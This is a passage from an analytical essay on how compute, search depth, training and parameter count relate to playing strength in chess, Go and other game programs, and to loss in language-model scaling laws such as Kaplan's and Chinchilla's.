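Extra compute thus added fewer plies of search in Go than in chess, and each line of search ended in a position that the program could not judge well. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, as Thompson and colleagues recall. It happened in about twenty years, largely because programmers found other ways to evaluate positions.

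### Deep Blue and Monte Carlo tree search

In chess, programmers could make steady progress by running much the same search on faster machines. The first program able to play a full game ran on an IBM mainframe in 1957. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined 200 million positions a second on 480 specialised processors.

Deep Blue's designers estimated that each tenfold increase in speed would add about 200 Elo points, and they used this estimate to plan their hardware. It is one of the clearest early forecasts of capability from compute, and it is fairly close to the 242 points that Thompson and colleagues later found. Besides speed, Deep Blue relied on an evaluation function that strong players and programmers had refined by hand.

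Go programs improved sharply after 2006, when researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method builds its search tree one simulated game at a time. It starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, favouring those that have done well so far and those it has rarely tried. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position and plays the rest of the game quickly, with random or nearly random moves. It then records the result for every move on the path. After thousands of simulated games, it plays the move it has tried most often.

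The quick games, called rollouts, replace an evaluation function, because an unfinished Go position is hard to judge but a finished one is easy to score under the rules. A single random game is weak evidence of who is winning, so the program averages thousands to get a rough estimate. More compute therefore lets it evaluate positions more accurately as well as search deeper. The program also concentrates its search on a few promising moves, so the branching factor of 250 matters less than it does in a full search.

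With Monte Carlo search, Go programs reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9 × 9 board. In 2008 the developers of one such program, MoGo, ran it on supercomputers, hoping to beat professionals on the full board. Silver, Hubert and colleagues note that chess programs with traditional Monte Carlo search were much weaker than those with alpha-beta search. A likely reason is that chess positions often depend on one exact sequence of moves, which random play seldom finds. How much compute helped depended on how well the method suited the game.

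### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind solved the evaluation problem in Go with neural networks. Its program AlphaGo used one network to suggest likely moves, which narrowed the search, and another to estimate who would win from a position. AlphaGo still used rollouts and combined their results with the second network's estimates. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

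Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. They reach this figure by assuming that AlphaGo had 75 times as many processors and that each was 100 times as powerful. They warn that the true number of processors may be much larger, so the estimate indicates little more than the order of magnitude.

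Earlier versions of AlphaGo first trained on human games. According to DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, starting with random moves. It had a single network, which produced a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result. To choose a move during the search, the program used the sum

Q + U, with U proportional to P / (1 + N)

where Q is the average value of the positions reached through the move so far, P is the probability that the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A move that looks good to the network gets attention early, but it has to produce good results to keep it. The program no longer needed rollouts, because the network evaluated each new position directly.

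The search usually chose better moves than the network alone, so the program used the search to train the network. After each game, it adjusted the network's parameters to bring p closer to the search's choices and v closer to the actual result. The improved network then guided a better search in the next round of games. Training thus turned compute used for search into knowledge stored in the parameters.

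DeepMind held a tournament between versions with five seconds of thinking time per move. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives these ratings:

| Program | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | not given | 3,055 |

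TPUs are Google's AI processors, and GPUs are graphics processors that are also commonly used for AI. AlphaGo Master used almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games.

Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's network, which corresponds to odds of more than 200,000 to 1 against the network alone. Parameter count and training compute were the same with and without search, so of the three measures only inference compute could have predicted the difference. At the speeds Silver and colleagues report for a smaller version, five seconds of search allows up to about 20,000 position evaluations, compared with one for the network alone. That is roughly 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in inference compute, though two data points are not enough to tell whether the gains were even.

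The network without search was also only 89 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 GPUs, so learning had replaced almost all the search that a program of that strength needed two years earlier.

Better design mattered as well. AlphaGo Zero with search was 1,446 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee on a twelfth as many TPUs. To find out why, DeepMind trained several networks on the same set of games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a newer type, the residual network, added more than 600 points, and merging its two networks into one added about 600 more. At 246 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 600-point gain is equivalent to using about 275 times the compute.

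Parameters, data and training compute all increased between the two main versions of AlphaGo Zero, so comparing them does not help separate the effect of parameters from that of training compute. The first version had 20 blocks of layers and trained for three days on 4.9 million games. The second had 40 blocks and trained for about 40 days on 29 million games.

DeepMind then applied nearly the same method to chess and called the program AlphaZero. In the preprint by Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million and lost none of 100 games. Critics could still object to the match conditions, and DeepMind ran a longer match. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the 2018 paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports speeds of 60,000 positions a second for AlphaZero and 60 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero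 won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero also won a match with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined.

AlphaZero's main result, a score of 57 percent, corresponds to a modest lead of about 52 Elo points. The many draws in top-level chess compress the Elo scale, so a large improvement in play may produce only a small gain in rating.

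AlphaZero's result shows that positions per second are a poor measure of compute when programs use different methods. Stockfish at the time scored each position with a simple weighted sum of hand-designed features, while AlphaZero ran a deep neural network. AlphaZero may well have done more arithmetic per second despite examining a thousandth as many positions. The two programs also ran on different kinds of processor, and DeepMind did not report total FLOP for either.

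Search speed during play also leaves out the compute used for training. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs for about nine hours, or about 45,000 TPU-hours, to generate AlphaZero's chess games against itself. AlphaZero then played on four TPUs, so a game with three hours of thinking time used little more than 12 TPU-hours. Search during play is a fair measure of Deep Blue's total compute because its designers tuned it largely by hand, but it leaves out most of AlphaZero's.

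Earlier chess programs with neural networks had lost to faster programs with simpler evaluation functions. The search method may have contributed. Alpha-beta search selects extreme scores, so one badly wrong evaluation can determine the move, while Monte Carlo search averages many evaluations, so some of the errors cancel out. Stockfish's developers later found another solution, a small neural network fast enough for alpha-beta search. According to Tang and colleagues, Stockfish was again the strongest chess program by 2020.

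### The historical regressions

Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line to Elo ratings against log compute in each game. Their results were:

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31 | 104 |
| Measure of compute | positions per second | billions of FLOP per second |
| Elo per tenfold increase | 242 | 246 |
| Standard error of the slope | 16 | 24 |
| R² | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Typical distance from the line, in Elo | 180 | 396 |

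The authors contrast this pattern with the power laws that economists usually assume, but the contrast disappears when playing strength replaces Elo.

The slopes are almost equal, but this is probably partly luck. Their standard errors allow for a true difference of 50 points or more. The branching factors don't predict a match either. If a ply were worth the same in both games and all programs used alpha-beta search, the slope in Go would be about 156, because a tenfold increase in compute adds fewer plies there. But most of the progress in Go came from other kinds of search, to which this calculation doesn't apply.

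The difference in R² is much larger. The standard deviation of the ratings is about 510 points in chess and 550 in Go, so a narrower range of ratings in Go does not explain it. Go programs with similar compute differed more in strength, so compute alone predicted a program's strength fairly well in chess but rather badly in Go. A typical chess program lay 180 points from the line, equivalent to a 5.5-fold difference in compute, while a typical Go program lay 396 points away, equivalent to a 41-fold difference.

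The history of the two games suggests an explanation. For at least four decades, the strongest chess programs used alpha-beta search with a hand-designed evaluation function, so they differed mainly in speed and gradual refinements. Go programs changed method twice, first to Monte Carlo search and then to neural networks, and each change made programs stronger at the same level of compute. Thompson and colleagues did not test this explanation by fitting a separate line for each method, so the size of the effect is unknown.

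The chess line can be badly wrong when the method changes. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, so the line predicts that it should be 726 points weaker, but it was about 52 points stronger. The line's estimate seems too high even for Deep Blue, at about 3,090, since Kasparov lost to it only narrowly and was rated about 2,800.

### Compute and algorithms improved together

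The regressions have the same weakness as Moravec's historical evidence, since methods improved along with computing power. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, observed in a 2018 blog post that chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. If both improved steadily, the regression gives compute the credit for both:

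measured slope ≈ true slope + a / g

Here a is the number of Elo points that better algorithms add each year, and g is the yearly growth of compute in orders of magnitude. In the chess data, g is about 0.14, or 38 percent a year. A measured slope of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute is equally consistent with compute adding all 242 points and algorithms adding none, or with compute adding 150 points per tenfold increase and algorithms adding 13 points a year.

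The R² values don't separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms that improved steadily over the same years. Thompson and colleagues write that compute explains 88 percent of the variation in chess and that other factors, such as algorithms that improved independently of compute, explain only 12 percent. But an algorithm that gets slightly better every year produces the same straight line as a computer that gets faster every year, so its contribution counts towards the 88 percent. In Go, algorithms improved in jumps, which show up as scatter around the line. The higher R² in chess may therefore reflect smoother improvement in algorithms rather than a smaller contribution from them.

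Regressing changes in Elo between successive programs on changes in log compute helps remove shared trends, such as steady improvement in algorithms, from the estimated slope. In Go, this method gave an estimate of 209 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 37, so most of the original slope remained. However, some of the largest increases in compute came with new methods, as when AlphaGo combined neural networks with far more hardware. Comparing successive programs can't separate the effects of two changes made in the same program.

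In chess the estimate was only 93 points, with a standard error of 55. The paper describes the relationship as statistically significant in every field it covers, but this estimate is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. It is hard to draw any conclusion from the estimate, because the test uses 82 differences, whereas the 31 programs in the main regression would give only 30, and the typical error is 1,767 Elo points, about half the rating of the best chess program.

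### Measurement of compute and ratings

The choice between positions per second and FLOP per second affects the slope only if the number of operations per position changes as programs get faster. If that number were constant, converting one measure to the other would shift the line sideways and leave its slope unchanged. But suppose programmers used each tenfold increase in compute to examine five times as many positions, with twice as many operations on each. A slope of 242 per tenfold increase in positions would then be only 169 per tenfold increase in operations. AlphaZero is an extreme case of using more compute to evaluate each position, and the two measures could diverge widely after it.

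The Go ratings are less certain than the chess ratings. In Go, the weaker player often starts with extra stones as a handicap. Thompson and colleagues inferred each program's rank from its human opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones, then converted ranks into Elo with a table from the European Go Federation. Ranks are coarse, and a program's rank may rest on few games. The resulting rating errors lower R² even if compute determines strength exactly. Errors in the compute figures, many of which came from tournament reports and personal communication, also lower R² and tend to flatten the slope. Some of the difference between 0.88 and 0.49 may therefore come from worse data.

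Chess programs' ratings also come from two sources: games against humans until 2006, and championships between programs afterwards. Stockfish's 2021 rating of 3,547 was 665 points above the highest human rating ever reached, but programs and humans no longer played enough serious games to check whether the two scales still matched.

The size of the increase in compute is also uncertain. Thompson and colleagues put the growth for Go at a factor of about 100 billion in one passage and 390 million in another. For chess, they give factors of 100 million and 140. They do not explain the discrepancy, though the figures may cover different periods.

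They also fitted lines to the logarithm of Elo, which gave an R² of 0.80 in chess and 0.63 in Go. These values are not directly comparable with those from the fits to Elo itself, because they measure variation on a different scale. The higher R² that the logarithm gave in Go therefore may not mean that ratings rose faster than a straight line, as they would if the newest methods ran on the largest computers. The zero point of Elo is also arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the logarithms but not the odds in any game, so the exponent of 0.05 from these fits has no clear meaning.

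Thompson and colleagues base their claim of causation partly on the regressions. They also argue that engineers have shown by experiment that more computing power improves performance, and that the owners of these systems would not otherwise have paid for ever larger machines. This is convincing evidence that compute helps. The argument from spending is weaker for chess after 1997, as Thompson and colleagues acknowledge, because developers spent less on hardware once Deep Blue had won. Neither argument shows that the effect is 242 points. Estimating its size requires holding the program fixed while changing its hardware or thinking time, as later experiments with old and new chess programs did.

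## Experiments with game programs: varying search, hardware and network size

Matches between two copies of one program can separate the effect of faster hardware from that of better algorithms, which the historical record cannot do. Both copies use the same algorithm, but one searches more. Programmers have run such matches since the 1970s. Newer experiments do the same with neural networks and can also vary the number of parameters.

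### One program with different amounts of search

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson (not the Thompson of the historical regressions) played the chess program Belle, which he helped build, against versions of itself that searched one ply deeper, with 20 games at each depth. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, a gap of about 240 Elo points. The four-ply version scored 5.5 against the five-ply version, a gap of about 170. With so few games, either figure could easily be wrong by 90 points. He then ran a round robin among the versions searching four through nine plies.

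The computer scientist Monty Newborn had suggested that doubling a chess program's speed adds 100 rating points. That is 332 points per tenfold increase, well above the 242 in the historical record. If each extra ply of search multiplies the work by 5.5, his rule implies about 250 points per ply. Belle followed the rule from four to six plies, but gained less from each further ply once its rating passed about 2000. Games at greater search depths took too long to play, so the Belle data cover little of the range in which the gains shrink.

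A series of matches with Houdini 3, a chess program from about 2013, covers much more of it. In each match, one copy examined twice as many positions per move as the other:

| Positions per move | Elo gained by doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

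The first tenfold increase in search added about 890 points and the last about 330. On average, each doubling added 87 percent as many points as the one before. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, all further doublings together would add only about 550 points.

Matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in strength. The developers of Stockfish measured a gap of 631 points between versions 3 and 13 in their own tests, but the gap was only 379 points on a rating list that included many different programs. The Houdini gains are therefore probably overstated, but this bias would explain their decline only if it were much stronger in shallow searches.

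Tests of Stockfish 8 in 2021 gave a curve of the same shape. Doubling the time allowance from 45 to 90 seconds gained only 14 points in 100 games, while each doubling at very low speeds gained far more. Chess programmers often assume a gain of 70 points per doubling. Stockfish 8 fell below that rate at about a million positions per move, and Houdini 3 only above four million. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), AlphaZero gained more from additional thinking time than conventional programs did.

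Seventy points per doubling is 233 points per tenfold increase, which is almost the historical slope. The trend across many programs can therefore be a straight line even though each program's curve bends. Better algorithms move the bend to higher levels of compute, and faster hardware then lets programmers run them at those levels.

### Old programs on new hardware and new programs on old

The Stockfish 8 tests also matched search speeds to those of home computers from past years. A 2020 estimate put the program at about 3,400 Elo on current hardware and about 3,000 on a PC from 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. On a Pentium III from 1999, Stockfish 8 examined 127,000 positions a second, about 1/1,600 of Deep Blue's rate.

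The reverse test runs an old program on a new computer. Good home processors became about eight times as fast between the releases of Stockfish 3 in 2013 and Stockfish 13 in 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute to play as well as Stockfish 13. The eightfold increase from faster hardware raised its rating by 189 points, which is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions in the rating list, or 30 percent of the 631-point gap in the developers' own tests.

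Over a longer period, hardware contributed a smaller share of the improvement. Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, had a rating of 2,415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium. On a rented modern server, searching about 200 times as many positions per move, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. This result puts it 941 ± 63 points behind Stockfish 13, at a rating of about 2,689. The 200-fold increase in compute added 274 points, or about 120 per tenfold increase. Hardware therefore accounted for 23 percent of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on its old machine and Stockfish 13 on a new one.

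That percentage is less certain than the match result, because the two starting ratings come from different lists, compiled about 25 years apart. If one list's ratings were 100 points too high relative to the other's, the share would be 16 or 28 percent, depending on which list was higher. The calculation also counts the benefit of Stockfish 13's neural network as an algorithmic improvement, although training the network took compute.

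The experimenter concluded that hardware accounts for about half the progress over ten years and 22 percent over 25 years. The share falls because each further increase in speed adds fewer points to an old program's rating, while a better algorithm raises the rating at every speed. The share also depends on the playing standard chosen. By one estimate from these data, modern algorithms would have let a team win the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. For the playing standard of 2015, algorithms matter more, because a program from 1995 could hardly reach it on any computer.

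The split changes again when both contributions are expressed in compute. Rebel 6 played level with Stockfish 13 when Rebel had 21 seconds per move and Stockfish had 0.026, so the algorithmic improvements were equivalent to about 800 times more compute. Hardware had provided a factor of 200. These factors are 2.9 and 2.3 orders of magnitude, so hardware's share is 44 percent instead of 23.

### Why the gains shrink

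Some people infer from these tests that Elo rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Since search depth grows with log compute, Elo would then rise by an equal amount each time the depth doubles, rather than with each extra ply. If compute also grows exponentially and better algorithms add a constant number of Elo points each year, hardware would add points in proportion to 1/t in year t. Hardware would therefore account for most of the early progress, and algorithms for most of the later progress.

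A double logarithm describes the slowdown better than a single one, but in the Houdini matches the gains shrank faster than it predicts. If strength followed a double logarithm of the number of positions per move, each doubling at around a million positions would gain about 5 percent less than the one before. The last three doublings each gained 14 to 19 percent less. A curve that approaches a ceiling fits these data better, though they come from one program playing itself.

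Draws are one reason for such a ceiling. Suppose the stronger program wins four decisive games for each one it loses. Without draws, it scores 80 percent, a lead of 241 Elo points. If 60 percent of the games are drawn, it scores 62 percent and its lead falls to 85 points. If 90 percent are drawn, its lead is 21 points. In AlphaZero's long match with Stockfish, the decisive games alone would have given a lead of about 565 points instead of 52.

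Perfect play is the other limit. Fogelson and colleagues point out that in a game without draws, a program's strength against a fixed opponent could in principle grow without bound. But if the opponent can draw one game in ten even against perfect play, no program can score more than 95 percent against it or lead it by more than about 510 rating points. Nobody knows how close chess programs are to perfect play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from 19 April 2026 of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, so at least Leela has room to improve.

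### Training compute and search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) varied training compute as well as search. He used Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has no draws, and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones could tell when his own programs reached perfect play. He used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and compared pairs of snapshots by having each pair play 1,024 games.

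Jones took the best snapshot on each board for each amount of training compute. The resulting frontier starts flat at the level of random play, climbs in a straight line against log compute, and levels off at perfect play. It climbs about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, twice the historical slope in chess and Go. Each additional row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Frontiers fitted to small boards predicted those on larger boards well, although Jones's formula fixes the same slope for all boards.

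Jones noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. The same happens in a lottery where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. A player with n draws against m wins with probability n / (n + m), so strength is proportional to compute, and Elo rises by exactly 400 points per tenfold increase. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this slope as a benchmark for AI agents, since an agent that only makes more independent attempts at a task should match it. Jones's fitted slope is steeper, and gives the agent with twice the compute about 70 percent of the games. Compared with the lottery, his agents gained more from training, while the chess and Go programs in the historical record gained less from speed.

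Jones also varied how many positions the trained agents searched per move, from 1 to 512, with 64 as the usual number. On the 9 × 9 board, an agent trained with ten times the compute could search about one-fifteenth as many positions and play equally well, until the search was down to one position. At this rate, searching 512 positions instead of one improves play as much as using about 200 times the training compute.

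An agent's training compute therefore predicts its strength only if one also knows how much it searches. Jones was surprised that training and search could replace each other so easily, since he had thought search needed much less compute. He explains that search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position that may arise. A team that needs a few strong games can save money by training less and searching more, while one that will play millions of games should train more.

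### Network size in Connect Four and Pentago

Jones varied network size and training length together, so his frontier does not isolate the effect of parameters. Neumann and Gros separated the two in Connect Four and Pentago. Their networks had hidden layers of 4 to 256 neurons, and every agent searched 300 steps per move. They trained six copies of each network from different random starting points and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

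In one comparison, Neumann and Gros trained every network for 10,000 steps, by which point more training made little difference. This gave the parameter law described earlier, a gain of 352 Elo points for each tenfold increase in parameters. In the other, they took the best agent at each level of training compute, which gave the compute law, a gain of 220 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

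The two laws agree when the network is the best size for the compute budget. Neumann and Gros divided the compute exponent by the parameter exponent to predict that the best size grows as the 0.62 power of compute, and the sizes of their best agents followed the prediction. Ten times the parameters therefore goes with about 41 times the compute, or 1.61 orders of magnitude. At 220 points per order of magnitude, that is a gain of about 355 points, which matches the parameter law's 352 apart from rounding. When networks are sized this way, parameters and compute predict strength equally well, since each determines the other.

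Compute and parameter count give different predictions away from the compute-optimal path. All the networks in the first comparison trained for the same number of steps, so one with ten times the parameters also used about ten times the compute. It was 352 points stronger, whereas the compute law would predict a gain of 220. The smaller networks had spent much of their compute on late training that improved them little, so compute overstated their strength. Parameter count overstates the strength of large networks that have trained only briefly. Early in training, a tenfold increase in parameters produced a much smaller gain.

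If the same law held for chess and Go, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had up to a hundred times too few parameters for the compute DeepMind used to train them. Neumann and Gros are cautious about this because chess and Go are far larger games than those they tested, and DeepMind used a different kind of network. A small network also has an advantage during play, since it can evaluate more positions in the same time.

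One Connect Four experiment gave every agent the same inference compute per move, so the smallest networks could search up to a hundred times as many steps as the largest. Playing strength still rose with network size, but only up to a certain size. That size was larger when agents had more compute per move. The best parameter count for a game program therefore depends on its compute per move as well as its training budget.

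*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) applies the compute law to tasks without an opponent. It converts two agents' results on the same evaluation set into a win rate, calculates Elo ratings from these win rates, and fits a straight line to the ratings against log training compute. The researchers chose a straight line because Elo is already logarithmic, so the fit by itself doesn't rule out other curves.

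### Games in which larger networks play worse

In Connect Four, the straight lines hold until play is nearly perfect. In Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds, the parameter law failed before that point. Strength rose as the 0.75 power of parameters among small and medium networks, but the largest networks were weaker than medium ones. A large network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can, so the decline came from training. Neumann and Gros think the parameter exponent would have been higher with longer training. The compute exponent was 0.37, or about 150 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute.

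Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same reversal in Checkers and looked for its cause. Zipf's law holds that the frequency of the nth most common item falls as a power of n. It describes words in a text, and Neumann and Gros found that positions in these games follow it too. Their networks learned common positions best, even though those were the hardest to solve. In Connect Four, the common positions come early in the game because the number of possible boards multiplies with every move.

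Oware and Checkers are different because players remove pieces from the board. Many games end in the same few nearly empty positions, so these positions are common, as openings are. Larger Oware networks predicted the results of these endings better than smaller ones did, but were worse at openings. The largest network first learned the openings and later partly forgot them. The loss mattered more than the gain, because a short search can solve most endings, while a mistake in the opening can decide the game.

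The explanation fits the order of events, but Neumann and Gros did not confirm it, because leaving all late positions out of the training data was not enough to fix the problem. Large networks also failed in a simpler game, but training succeeded there after the researchers added a rule from AlphaGo Zero that a new network replaces the old one only if it wins a match against it. A different training method may therefore restore the benefit of size. Neumann and Gros note that chess and Go games don't converge on a few endings in this way.

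### A self-play chess program at different search budgets

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess network with 6.32 million parameters by the AlphaZero method. It took two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, at a rental cost of $43.20. He then trained a network with about 470,000 parameters on 20 million positions from the self-play games, and tested both against Stockfish 13:

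| Searches per move | Elo, 6.32 million parameters | Elo, 470,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | not tested |
| 100 | 2,456 | not tested |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | not tested |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

A search here is one pass down the tree of moves. Searching added 1,593 points to the larger network, but the last three tenfold increases in the number of searches added 469, 189 and 137. A single figure for the points gained per tenfold increase in inference compute would therefore be badly wrong at one end of the range or the other.

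Some of this flattening comes from the measurements. To save time, the program followed 16 lines at once in its deepest searches, which makes each search less informed. In a test at 1,000 searches, this lowered the rating by about 45 points. In the matches that set these ratings, draws also rose from 24 percent of games without search to 56 percent at 100,000 searches. The ratings depend on an older calibration of Stockfish at fixed search limits, and at 100 searches, the ratings calculated from games against two different opponents were 128 points apart.

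Even with 100,000 searches, the small network performs slightly worse than the larger network with 1,000, although the margins of error overlap. It has about a thirteenth of the parameters, and each evaluation takes roughly that fraction of the arithmetic, so its 100,000 searches take about seven times as much inference compute as the larger network's 1,000.

In shallower searches, a small network could make up for its size by searching more. An earlier network of about the same size was 291 points weaker than its teacher when both made 64 searches. When it made 850 searches against the teacher's 64, the network evaluations took equal arithmetic and Braun could no longer measure a difference. At that depth, inference compute predicted strength better than parameter count did. In equal time, however, the small network made only 186 searches and was 166 points weaker, because running the search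 also takes time. Even for the networks alone, arithmetic doesn't predict speed exactly. In one of Braun's tests, a network 112 channels wide evaluated fewer positions per second than one 128 channels wide that did more arithmetic.

### Chess without search

The last set of experiments removes search during play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 to make 15 billion estimates of the value of legal moves in 10 million chess games. They trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict these values. In play, the network rates each legal move and the program chooses the one rated highest. Their best network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on the website Lichess. The networks did not fully reproduce Stockfish's play.

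*Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* questioned that description, pointing out that the network imitates Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move and that the system needed workarounds for some quirks. Its author later added that unpublished results from the DeepMind team supported the claimed strength. The network's own training compute leaves out the Stockfish searches it learned from, which take about 24 years of processor time for 15 billion estimates at 50 milliseconds each.

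Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, built networks called Chessformers that represent the geometry of the board better. They compared them with the networks of Ruoss and colleagues on a rating scale for programs, which runs lower than the Lichess scale:

| Network | Parameters | FLOP per move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, small | 9 million | 14 billion | 2,007 | 85.5% |
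| Ruoss and colleagues, medium | 136 million | 215 billion | 2,224 | 92.1% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, large | 270 million | 427 billion | 2,299 | 93.5% |
| Chessformer, small | 6 million | 0.2 billion | 2,105 | 65.3% |
| Chessformer, large | 243 million | 13 billion | 2,347 | 93.5% |
| Chessformer, large, rating every move | 243 million | 256 billion | 2,385 | 97.6% |

Within the first family, parameters and inference compute both rise thirtyfold and the rating rises by 292 points, or about 200 points for each tenfold increase. Across families, neither measure predicts the ranking well. The small Chessformer beats a network with 50 percent more parameters while using about a seventieth of the compute per move. The large Chessformer is slightly stronger than a network of similar size that uses more than 30 times the compute.

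How a network uses its compute also matters. The large Chessformer can choose a move in one evaluation, or it can evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the move that leads to the best one. The second method takes about 20 times as much compute and raises its rating by only 38 points. The same change raised the rating of AlphaZero's network by 233 points. The networks also rank differently on puzzles than in games, since the small Chessformer has a higher rating than the 9-million-parameter network but solves far fewer puzzles.

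A newer test casts doubt even on the order within the first family. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the three networks of Ruoss and colleagues at 2,403, 2,584 and 2,505, with the 136-million-parameter network ahead of the one twice its size. The margins of error for those two do not overlap. It also rates a 51-million-parameter network at 1,873 and an 86-million-parameter network at 1,784. Different developers trained these two on different data, which parameter count does not measure.

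Search raised the rating of a 231-million-parameter model in that comparison from 1,687 to 2,001 but took about 30 times as long per move, a gain of roughly 200 points per tenfold increase in time. Leela's BT4 network is much stronger than that model when neither searches. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4 as grandmaster-level when it picks moves in a single pass, but the one match it reports is a 5–0 win over a player rated above 2100, some way below grandmaster level.

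Adding parameters helps only if the training task and data give the network more to learn. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) trained transformers on 100,000 chess games. A network trained to predict only the next move chose the right move 36.9 percent of the time with four layers and 36.6 percent with eight. When the training task also included predicting future positions, going from four layers to eight raised accuracy from 42.6 to 48.7 percent.

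A lack of training data can also limit performance. Allie, a 355-million-parameter model trained to play like a human, went through its collection of human games about 40 times. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that doubling the model's size made it only slightly better at predicting human moves, because there were too few games to train on.

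## Training experiments: how loss depends on parameters, data and compute

Researchers run the same kind of controlled experiment on language models that Neumann and Gros ran in Connect Four, but they measure loss instead of Elo. They train many models of one architecture with different numbers of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and record each model's final loss. Training compute is about 6ND, so the results also show how loss depends on compute.

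### The first power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When no other factor limited performance, loss fell as a power law, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5 percent. The network's shape mattered much less than its size. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 at a fixed parameter count changed the loss by only a few percent, which made parameter count a convenient summary of a model.

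The parameter law applies to models trained on ample data until their loss nearly stops falling, and the compute law applies to models of the best size for their compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best size grows as the 0.73 power of compute and the number of training tokens as the 0.27 power. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Over the next two years, developers built much larger models but trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

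The estimate was too high, partly because of the learning-rate schedule. Developers make gradually smaller adjustments to the parameters during training, and much of the improvement comes near the end of this process. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every model and used measurements from the middle of long runs as the results of shorter ones. This made training on less data look worse than it was and distorted their estimate of the best split between parameters and data.

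Their decision to leave out the parameters that encode the vocabulary also contributed, because these make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) cite later work in which including the vocabulary parameters raised the fitted parameter exponent from 0.135 to 0.366.

### The Chinchilla formula

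For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run and used three methods to estimate the exponent relating the best model size to compute. Comparing training curves gave 0.50, training models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets gave 0.49, and fitting a single formula to all the final losses gave 0.46. As compute increases, parameters and training tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate. In a direct test at 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat one with 4.7 billion, which was close to the size the older law recommended.

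The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on finite data. The first of these two terms shrinks only as N grows and the second only as D grows, so more data cannot reduce the loss that comes from a small model.

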